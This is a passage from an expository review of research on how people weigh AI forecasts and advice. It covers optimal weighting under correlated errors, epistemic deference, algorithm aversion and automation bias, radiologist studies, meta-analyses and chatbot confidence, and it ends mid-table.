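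Amin and colleagues also conclude that, as AI improves, relying on it alone eventually becomes the best choice. This follows only if people never learn to allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. In their model, someone who combines the two properly never does worse than the AI alone, so the result is an argument against combining them by instinct. A formula with the right weights could still use the person's evidence, but choosing those weights would require measuring the overlap in real jobs, which they leave to later work.

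### When you don't know how good the AI is

A new model often comes with no record on the user's own problem. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers a person who knows their own accuracy and can ask the AI for as many estimates as they like. The person can therefore see how closely the AI's estimates follow their own, but has too few outcomes to know how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth. A scientist is in this position when asking a language model to predict the results of experiments that would take months to run.

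If a person knew how good the AI was, any information it had beyond their own would be useful. If they don't know, agreement is hard to interpret, because the two estimates may agree when both are accurate or when both contain the same mistakes. The best weight for the less accurate of two sources can even be negative, as it was for the grower's estimate at a correlation of 0.75. The person may therefore not know which way to adjust their own estimate after seeing the AI's.

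Byun and Wilder work out when some use of the AI is guaranteed to reduce the person's expected squared error. Let θ be the truth, H the person's estimate and A the AI's. Let δ be the lowest covariance between A and θ that the person considers possible, and γ the highest possible covariance between the errors of H and A. A guaranteed gain exists if and only if

γ < δ × Var(H | θ) / Var(H)

The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. The worst plausible amount of shared error, γ, must be smaller than that share multiplied by δ, the AI's lowest plausible link with the truth. If δ is 0.5 and the share is 40%, γ must be below 0.2. For an expert with only 10% noise and the same δ, γ must be below 0.05, so an expert needs much stronger assurance that the AI doesn't share their mistakes. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated,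 any positive δ is enough.

This exact condition assumes normally distributed errors, but Byun and Wilder show that a guaranteed gain is also possible without that assumption when the errors are negatively related. They also extend the idea to yes-or-no decisions. Because the AI's quality is uncertain, the person calculates both a cautious and a generous probability from its estimate. The person acts if even the cautious probability is high enough to justify acting, holds back if even the generous one is too low, and otherwise ignores the AI.

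Byun and Wilder measured how closely people's errors correlated with those of two 2025 language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench questions about world events and 0.216 on predictions of effect sizes in 43 social science experiments. They also tried prompts that asked the models to be contrarian or to reason differently from people. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, falling to −0.338 with the contrarian prompt on the social science experiments. In that case, combining the human and model forecasts cut the error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone, up from about 3% with the ordinary prompt.

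The figure of 0.963 probably overstates the problem. The average squared errors on those questions were 0.514 for people and 0.451 for the AI. If these are ordinary Brier scores, both did far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, so the sample or the scoring may have been unusual. Some correlation is also unavoidable when an outcome can only be 0 or 1. If one forecaster always gives 45% and another always gives 55%, both will be about 50 percentage points too low when the event happens and about 50 too high when it doesn't. Their errors then correlate perfectly, even though neither copied the other. It would be more useful to test whether people and AI give unusually low probabilities to the same events among those that happened, and unusually high probabilities to the same events among those that didn't.

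### Why no simple rule is always safe

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that even when the grower and the AI are both perfectly calibrated, a fixed rule for yes-or-no decisions, such as averaging their probabilities, can almost never be trusted to do no harm.

Their theorem covers two or more calibrated forecasters predicting an event that either happens or doesn't. Accuracy is the share of correct yes-or-no answers, and a forecaster working alone answers yes when the probability is above 50%. A combination rule sees only the stated probabilities, p₁ to pₙ, and always returns the same answer for the same numbers. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate forecaster in every possible setting. The theorem is:

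Every reliable rule follows one fixed forecaster, k, whenever all the stated probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. The answer is yes if p_k > ½ and no if p_k < ½. If p_k = ½, the answer is always the same.

Any rule that gives a second, uncertain forecaster a real say will therefore do worse than every forecaster in some settings. Following their proof, here is such a setting with 32 nights:

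| Nights | One forecaster | The other | Average | Frost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 25% | 52.5% | Never |
| 24 | 80% | 100% | 90% | Always |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 62.5% | Always |

In each row, the grower gives the first probability on half of the nights and the AI gives it on the other half. Both are perfectly calibrated. Each gives 80% on 15 nights, 12 of which have frost, and 25% on four nights, one of which has frost. Each makes four mistakes working alone. The average of their probabilities is above 50% every night, so using it means predicting frost every time, which results in six mistakes. Using the more confident forecast each night also results in six.

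Calibration doesn't prevent this because it describes each forecaster separately. When the grower gives an 80% chance of frost, frost follows four times in five overall, but never when the AI gives 25%. Someone who had recorded both forecasts and the outcomes would notice this pattern, predict no frost on those six nights and make no mistakes.

The theorem makes an exception for forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, which are safe to follow because a calibrated forecaster who gives them is always right. In this example, the grower could follow the AI when it gives 0% or 100% and make all the other decisions, which would reduce the grower's mistakes from four to three. A forecast of 99% isn't guaranteed to be safe to follow, because such forecasts may be badly wrong in just those cases where the other forecaster disagrees.

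The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no accuracy. Under squared error, the average of the probabilities can never do worse than the less accurate forecaster. On these 32 nights, the average has a Brier score of 0.068, against 0.098 for each forecaster alone. So the average gives better probabilities, even though someone whose threshold for acting is 50% would make worse decisions with it. A grower who acts above 4% would protect the crop on all 32 nights, whether they used the average or either forecaster.

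The theorem only rules out a guarantee for someone who knows nothing about how the forecasts relate to each other. It doesn't show that combining forecasts usually fails. Peng and colleagues point out that methods with guarantees either assume the forecasts are independent or learn from joint records. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) adds that a person doesn't have to apply one uniform rule and can use details of the case to spot the AI's errors. The theorem doesn't cover this either, because its rules use only the probabilities, but using those details helps only if the person can tell when the AI is wrong.

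Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that researchers can measure complementarity only once the outcomes are in. A grower who has done better with the AI than either would have done alone has good evidence that the arrangement works, but can't tell from the overall score whether to follow the AI or their own judgement tonight.

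### Should an expert's view replace your own reasons?

Philosophers have long disputed similar questions about human experts. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski defends a view called preemption. On this view, if you recognise someone as an authority on a subject, their belief gives you a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason "replaces" your other reasons. You may remember your own reasons, but you stop weighing them. Zagzebski compares this to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it, without considering how much of a hurry they are in.

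The main argument for preemption comes from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and you answer 70% correctly, with independent errors. In 100 questions, you will disagree on about 34, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. If you always follow it, you will be right 90% of the time. If you stick to your own view on a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random, you will be right only 85% of the time.

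Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time.

The argument assumes that "there is no other relevant information available", as Raz states in a passage quoted by Lackey (2018) in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. A person who could pick out the seven disagreements in which the AI was wrong would be right 97% of the time. The argument therefore shows that you shouldn't override a better source unless you have a good way of choosing when to do so, which is a weaker claim than Zagzebski's conclusion.

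Lackey also objects that preemption leaves people defenceless against absurd or harmful claims. Suppose a churchgoer regards a pastor as an authority on morals, and the pastor declares that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces all the churchgoer's own evidence, the churchgoer has no grounds left for rejecting the claim. Lackey would rather people treat experts as advisers and consider their views along with everything else they know. But her earlier paper, *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, argues against any blanket policy, whether that means always adding an expert's reasons to your own or always replacing your own with the expert's.

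Thomas Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends preemption against the objection that it would have people accept absurd claims. Grundmann argues that a claim can sound outrageous and still be true, so its strangeness alone is no reason to reject it. People can still rely on other evidence, such as disagreement among experts or a logical mistake. That seems right for a surprising forecast, but these checks won't always be enough, since someone can be confidently wrong without making a logical mistake or being contradicted by another expert.

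Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, states complete deference as a rule about probabilities. Let P be your probabilities and P′ the adviser's. You treat the adviser as an expert about H if

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)

So if a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, you also believe 60%. This makes sense only if the forecaster has all your relevant information and judges it well. Elga imagines a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain without knowing that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should then defer to what the forecaster would believe with your extra information, X:

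P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

Elga calls someone you treat this way a guru. Under Elga's rule, you keep the forecaster's judgement and add only the fact the forecaster lacked, which here is the cloud seeding. Strict preemption fails in this case because you would believe the forecaster's 5% and disregard the seeding. Giving the 5% some weight beside your own guess isn't right either, since you may be a poor judge of the weather.

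It also shows how a thermometer reading should change a 20% forecast of frost. Suppose the thermometer in the orchard's hollow shows 1°C at ten in the evening. In the grower's diary, readings that low are four times as common before frosts as before frost-free nights. Multiplying the forecast's odds of 1 to 4 by that ratio would give even odds, or 50%. But the AI also receives readings from a nearby weather station, so many of those cold evenings already had a high forecast. Among past nights with a forecast of about 20%, low readings came before 60% of frosts and 40% of frost-free nights, a ratio of only 1.5, so the forecast should rise to 27%.

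Preemption would leave the forecast at 20%, and treating the thermometer as wholly independent evidence would raise it to 50%. A grower who protects the crop only above 30% would protect it at 50% but not at 27%. Using the ratio from nights with similar forecasts solves the problem, because it measures what the thermometer adds to the information already in the AI's forecast. However, one grower may have very few such nights on record.

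Jäger's survey *Epistemic Authority* (2022) describes how Constantin and Grundmann defend preemption against cases like this. They argue that a question is no longer within an expert's domain if you have a method for settling it that is at least as good as the expert's. They give the example of an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible on an evening when anyone can look up and check. Jäger objects that astronomers would then lose their authority whenever someone confirmed their predictions, which seems absurd. Their argument also doesn't help much with the thermometer, which is no better than the AI at predicting frost but still adds information to its forecast.

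Some critics of preemption make the opposite mistake. Jäger reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that an expert's agreement and a further reason of your own support a belief better than the expert's agreement alone, provided the two reasons are logically independent and neither makes the other less likely. Those conditions aren't enough. If an AI knew about the phone call and gave 60%, the call and the forecast meet them, since a strained call makes a high forecast more likely, but counting the call again should leave the probability at 60%. A reason of your own should change an expert's stated probability only if it adds information that the probability doesn't already reflect.

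Bayes' rule therefore covers the cases both sides describe. It is right to replace your judgement with the expert's when the expert has used all your evidence well, and to add your own reasons when some of your evidence is new to the expert. Elga also argues that you should give an adviser's judgement equal weight when it is as good as yours, which is also the best weighting for two sources with equal errors.

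Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes that people should normally defer to an AI with a proven advantage. They should reconsider if the question lies outside the area in which the AI has been tested, the AI shows a pattern of errors, an equally reliable source disagrees, or they have evidence that the AI probably didn't consider. Lange presents this as an alternative to preemption, but outside those four situations his advice is much the same. People can use the list to decide when to reconsider, but not how far to move from the AI's answer.

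Lange's fourth situation is also hard to recognise. He notes that because people can't see how a successful AI reached its answer, they may assume it has already taken their reasons into account. With a language model, the grower can at least test this by describing the phone call and asking for a new forecast. If the same model made the first forecast without information about the call, the second is an estimate of P′(H | X), though its accuracy is limited by how well the model interprets a strained phone call.

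## How do people weigh machine predictions, and does the result beat the machine alone?

Most people who see a forecast don't calculate the best weight to give it. To find out what they do instead, psychologists run a simple experiment. A participant estimates a quantity, sees a piece of advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the participant has moved:

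weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a grower expects tonight's low to be 3°C, sees a forecast of 1°C and settles on 2.4°C. The grower has moved 0.6°C of the 2°C towards the forecast, giving it a weight of 30%. The weight can range from 0% for ignoring the advice to 100% for adopting it.

People usually adjust their estimates too little in response to advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people in earlier experiments typically gave advice from other people a weight of 30–35%. The best weight is 50% if the adviser is a randomly chosen participant, who is on average just as accurate. The shortfall makes little difference in that case if the errors are independent, since a weight of 30% still cuts the typical error by 24%, compared with 29% at the best weight.

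Moving too little costs more when the adviser is much better. In the earlier temperature example, the grower was typically wrong by 2°C and the AI by 1°C. If their errors are independent, the result depends on the weight as follows:

| Weight the grower gives the AI | Typical error of the final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00°C |
| 30% | 1.43°C |
| 45% | 1.19°C |
| 60% | 1.00°C |
| 80% | 0.89°C |
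| 100% | 1.00°C |

At 30%, the grower does much better than before but still much worse than the AI. Ordinary caution alone therefore produces augmentation without complementarity.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg and colleagues tested whether people discount advice more when they think a machine produced it. They asked 202 participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph, and then showed everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the truth. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. On average, participants moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people. The gap was similar for forecasts of song rankings (37% against 21%) and of romantic attraction (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues also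 asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction, and on average they expected participants to rely more on the advice attributed to people.

The participants still gave the algorithm too little weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told people that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 participants. One more guess adds almost nothing to an average of 314, so the best weight was close to 100%, but people gave the advice 34%. They gave 24% to advice from one randomly chosen person, for which the best weight was 50%, so they underweighted the algorithm by more than they underweighted the person.

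People also trust algorithms less when the alternative is their own judgement. In another experiment, where participants chose whose estimate would decide their bonus, 88% chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals on four tasks, including three forecasts of business and world events. The public again gave more weight to the algorithm than to people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. With algorithmic advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. However, the accuracy comparison covers only three events, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them. It gave a 12% chance that a government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and the sanctions were imposed two days before the deadline.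 The experiment is good evidence that experts discount advice, but weak evidence of how much accuracy they lose by doing so.

### Algorithm aversion

The participants in those experiments had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied how people respond after they have seen one err. In the first study, 361 people used application files to predict how well business students had done. Before the real test, some participants saw 15 predictions by a statistical model alongside the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students.

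The model was the better choice in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and almost twice as large when they ranked US states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Of those who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better, but this group was among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, seeing the model's predictions lowered average confidence in it from 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. People who saw their own larger errors did not become significantly less confident in themselves.

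The findings on algorithm "aversion" and "appreciation" conflict less than those names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that, in the earlier studies, participants who had not seen how the model performed either preferred it or were indifferent. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms but lose it quickly when they see them make errors, while forgiving their own. The format of the choice also matters. Logg's participants could usually move part of the way towards the advice, but Dietvorst's had to rely entirely on one source. In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

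People sometimes keep relying on advice after seeing it miss. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants in a university course played a city manager who forecasts such things as the number of applications for a grant. They received advice that the researchers had prepared beforehand and labelled as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Participants learned the outcome after each round, so they could see when the advice had missed. They still gave the city's AI an average weight of 38%, the personal AI 41% and the human expert 44%. The tasks differed and came in a fixed order, so the small gaps between the sources mean little, but the overall level is close to what psychologists found before AI assistants existed.

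Those averages apply only to advice that people have seen. In ten later rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's forecast. When the code had four characters, they saw the forecast in only half the rounds, and 20 of the 69 participants never saw it, so their weight of advice was zero regardless of the forecast's quality.

Many people form an opinion of a tool before they knowingly use it. The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports a 2026 survey of more than 6,000 UK adults about physics-based forecasts and forecasts that AI might produce in future. About 80% would be confident making decisions with the physics-based forecasts, and about 40% with the AI ones. Around 78% thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, compared with 45% for AI. By then, AI ensembles were outperforming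 physics-based ones on many measures, so public trust did not reflect accuracy.

The survey answers are understandable, because people have used physics-based forecasts for decades and the Met Office did not yet issue forecasts from AI models alone. This may also explain why the word "AI" lowered confidence in the survey when the word "algorithm" raised the weight of advice in Logg's experiments. The alternative in the survey was a familiar service with a long record, rather than the opinion of strangers as in Logg's experiments. The survey does not show what people would do with an AI forecast on their phone, where they might not notice which kind of model had produced it.

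### Automation bias

Automation bias, the opposite of aversion, means deferring too much to a machine. People are more prone to it when checking the advice is tedious or when the display makes the advice look well supported.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from the language model GPT-5.1, chosen so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the model's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details. In this set of listings, the final advice was no more accurate when those two assessments agreed than when they conflicted.

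Participants nevertheless took agreement as a sign that the advice was right. Showing the separate assessments raised the share of correct advice people followed from 70% to 75%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 42% to 36%. Conflict between the assessments made no difference to their decisions, although the researchers had expected it to make people more cautious. Agreement between sources is often a good sign in ordinary life, but the experiment deliberately made it uninformative.

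Written explanations had a similar effect. They raised the share of correct advice that people followed by about five percentage points but did not clearly change how often people rejected wrong advice. Overall accuracy improved only because the advice was usually right, not because the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern on harder questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. These people were 17.4 percentage points more accurate than people without help on questions the AI had answered correctly, but only 5.3 points more accurate on questions it had got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. When checking was tedious, such as when it meant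 reading a long text, participants sometimes used a suggestion as a shortcut. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

The same group of people can trust an AI too much and too little. Across all versions of the used-car experiment, participants rejected 28% of the correct advice and accepted 61% of the wrong advice. Urging them to trust the AI more would have led them to accept more wrong advice as well as more correct advice.

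### How radiologists combine an AI's probabilities with their own

Most participants in these experiments were amateurs, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays and estimated the probability of various conditions. Depending on the case, they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

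The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its probabilities with a radiologist's would have beaten 86% of them. Yet seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though it narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, cut their average error by 4%.

The AI had no effect on average because its gains and losses cancelled out. It helped when it gave a very low probability that a condition was present, and when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when it gave a middling probability, and when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong.

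Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model based on Bayes' rule. In simplified form:

log(final odds) = log(radiologist's odds) + b × log(AI's likelihood ratio)

If the likelihood ratio measures only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own evidence, as it should, the correct value of b is 1. A higher value is automation bias, and a lower one is automation neglect. The radiologists' behaviour fitted a value below 1, so they gave the AI too little weight.

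Giving the AI's predictions too little weight cannot by itself explain why the AI made some diagnoses worse. A radiologist who adjusts in the right direction but not far enough may miss some of the benefit, but any decision that changes will improve. The harm arose because the radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, the radiologist gives this patient 5%, and the AI gives 40%. Taken alone, the AI's figure is evidence for the condition, since it raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2.67. But suppose the AI is reacting to a faint shadow that the radiologist has already seen and dismissed, and that it gives 40% to such shadows equally often in sick and healthy patients. Its figure then adds no information, and the estimate should stay at 5%. A radiologist who treats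 the 2.67 as new evidence but sets b at one half ends up at 7.9%, so underweighting the AI reduces the error without removing it.

Amin and colleagues assume this mistake in their theory of overlapping evidence, and here radiologists made it while doing something close to their normal work. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Given how the radiologists actually used the AI, the best arrangement in Agarwal's calculations sent most patients to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's probabilities. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, it would have sent many more to a radiologist with the AI.

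### Does the combination beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. To compare results across tasks that were scored differently, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

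On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an AI outperformed about 74% of people without one. But the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). For tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, which are the closest to acting on a forecast, g was −0.27.

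The results behind this average depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), although it still did much better than people working alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and in the other they identified birds in photographs. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same in both tasks. The last three rows below are a rough calculation, which assumes that people and the AI made independent errors, and that the pair was right whenever both were right alone and wrong whenever both were wrong.

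| | Hotel reviews | Bird images |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Cases where exactly one would be right alone | 48% | 36% |
| Share of those cases the pair got right | 60% | 86% |
| Share it would get right by always following the better one | 69% | 61% |

When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they would have done better by always following the AI than by choosing between its answer and their own. In identifying birds, however, they chose far better than any fixed rule could. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one is unlikely to notice when the AI has misjudged it.

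But the general reversal would appear to some extent even without such skill. In the temperature example, a grower who gave the AI a weight of 30% had a typical error of 1.43°C, worse than the AI's 1°C. If the accuracies were swapped, so that the grower was typically wrong by 1°C and the AI by 2°C, the same weight would produce an error of 0.92°C, better than either alone. A person who always moves a little towards the advice will therefore show complementarity with a weaker AI and do worse than a stronger AI would alone. This can't fully explain the bird results, because people can't average their answer with the AI's when choosing between species.

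### Do the results hold for newer AI?

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that these experiments predate today's leading language models, mostly involve simple classifiers and vary widely, so the averages may not describe work with current systems.

A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers. By late October they had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI by itself, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

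The difference between −0.35 and the earlier −0.23 is well within the uncertainty of both estimates, so it is not evidence that people have become worse at using AI. The new figure also has weaknesses. The experiments that tested the AI alone are a small and possibly unusual group, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it were probably out of date by the time it appeared. Still, a nearly separate set of studies shows the same pattern, so the original result is unlikely to have been peculiar to old classifiers.

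The used-car experiment shows how the loss can arise with a more recent model. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%. The overrides therefore lowered accuracy by a net 11 percentage points, from the AI's 75% to about 64%. Mishra and colleagues had no group that judged prices without the AI, so they couldn't tell whether its advice made people more accurate than they would have been alone.

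The participants did have some ability to spot errors. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they were about 1.4 times as likely to override the AI when it was wrong. But there were three correct pieces of advice for every wrong one, so they had to be more than three times as likely just to break even. In general, if the AI is right in a fraction *a* of yes-or-no cases, overriding it improves accuracy only if

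(share of wrong advice rejected) / (share of correct advice rejected) > a / (1 − a)

If an AI is right 90% of the time, people must be more than nine times as likely to reject its wrong advice as its correct advice for their overrides to improve accuracy. If it is right 95% of the time, they must be more than nineteen times as likely. So if people get no better at noticing errors as the AI improves, they will lose more from their overrides unless they also override it less often. This rule assumes that accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally harmful, which is not true of frost protection.

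Xu and colleagues used software, rather than people, to choose between human and AI answers. They collected separate answers from people and from GPT-5-mini to questions about science, long documents, factual claims and attempts at deception. The software then chose an answer to each question using rules based on how confident each side was. On the test questions, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, the majority answer of a few people 49.9%, and the best combination 69.3%. The gain is about four questions out of 952, far too few to distinguish from luck.

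The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have raised accuracy to no more than about 78%. The software could not identify those questions because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the questions about deception, its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. The people were paid volunteers, not specialists, so a panel of chemists might have added more on the chemistry questions.

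The results were more promising on a test of spotting hidden motives in conversations. People and the AI scored about the same, at 83% and 82%, but people recognised manipulation while the AI recognised technical threats. When their strengths differ in this way, combining their judgements can improve the result, if someone can work out which cases each should handle.

### AI assistants for human forecasters

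In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions about world events and a language model to consult as they wished. One group's model was instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another group's model was instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

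Both of the stronger assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group. Surprisingly, the deliberately bad one helped about as much as the good one. People may have filtered out some of its errors or benefited simply from discussing the question. But one question with extreme results had a large influence on these figures. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by about 40% and the bad one by just under 30%.

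This is evidence of augmentation, because people did better with a strong assistant than with a weak one. It doesn't show complementarity, because the main comparison was not with the assistant's own forecasts. In 2024 the best forecasters were clearly ahead of language models, so a good forecaster could treat an assistant's forecasts as useful but less accurate than their own. The best AI systems are now roughly level with professional forecasters, so an ordinary user who moves a third of the way towards such a system's forecast will probably improve on their original forecast but still do worse than the system.

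Unless people change how they respond to advice, they will also miss most of the benefit of further progress in AI. In the temperature example, the AI had a typical error of 1°C, and the grower gave it a weight of 30%, so the combined forecast had an error of 1.43°C. If a new model halves the AI's error to 0.5°C and the grower still gives it 30%, the combined error falls only to 1.41°C, because almost all of it comes from the grower's own estimate.

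The findings apply less well to people who know something the AI doesn't. In the admissions and used-car experiments, the person and the machine worked from the same files or listings, so the person had little to add except a different reading of them. The radiologists had the clinical history, which made them more accurate. A grower who has just spoken to a worried buyer is in a similar position, at least until someone tells the AI about the call.

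## What changes when the source is a chatbot giving advice?

Suppose the grower tells a chatbot about the strained phone call with the overseas buyer and asks whether to look for a second buyer. The chatbot gives sensible-sounding advice about late payments, export insurance and how to approach new customers, but no probability that the current buyer will cancel. The grower therefore has no number to compare with a threshold for acting or to combine with other evidence by Bayes' rule.

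The advice also has no track record, because the chatbot's answer is about one buyer and one contract, and nobody will write down whether it was right. A frost service, by contrast, issues the same kind of forecast every night, and anyone with a thermometer can check it.

A weather model also works from its own measurements, whereas a chatbot has only the facts the grower types in, with whatever slant the grower gives them. A grower who adds that the export agent isn't worried may get a calmer answer than one who leaves that out.

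### How much does a stated probability mean?

The grower can ask for the missing number, and most chatbots will give one. The leading forecasting systems show that language models can produce good probabilities, but developers built those systems for forecasting and tested them on many questions. A percentage from an ordinary chatbot comes without that evidence of accuracy.

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) shows that such percentages can be badly wrong. The researchers asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, for the probability that a learner would get each step of a problem right. Its probabilities were too high by 33 percentage points on average, and by 47 points when the model had more context. They also had almost no resolution, since their correlation with the learners' results was only 0.03 with little context and 0.10 with more. Yet the model gave similar numbers each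 time the researchers repeated the question. Relabelling could remove the overestimate, but the corrected numbers would all be close to the base rate.

Predicting a student's success is a different task from judging one's own answers, and there are few good measurements of the newest chatbots' stated confidence in their own answers. Xu and colleagues' tests of GPT-5-mini offer some guidance. In those tests, the model's confidence often did not help to spot its errors. Until the grower has a record comparing a chatbot's percentages with what happened, a stated "80%" is best read as "probably".

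### What readers infer from a fluent answer

A language model often contains better information about its reliability than its text shows. It generates an answer by computing a probability for each possible next word. Researchers can use those probabilities to see how much more likely the model was to give one answer than another, but users normally see only the text.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They took pairs of one correct and one wrong answer and checked how often the correct one had the higher confidence, where guessing would give 50%.

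| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The readers did little better than chance, and on the multiple-choice questions they also thought the models more accurate than they were.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers became less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". Longer explanations made them more confident, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' confidence was better calibrated and they were better at spotting wrong answers.

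But the readers' own answers did not improve. Most knew little about the subjects, and when they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't give a reader a better one, although it can be a good reason to ask someone else.

These models are now old, and there is little newer evidence. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences between the medical answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were the ones laypeople found harder to understand. Fifteen raters are too few to settle much, but the result gives no reason to think readers have become better at judging chatbots.

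### A trial of medical chatbots with the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2024 experiment on how ordinary people use a chatbot to make medical decisions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then gave 1,298 UK adults one or two scenarios each and asked them what care was needed and which conditions they had considered. Three groups used a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

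| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
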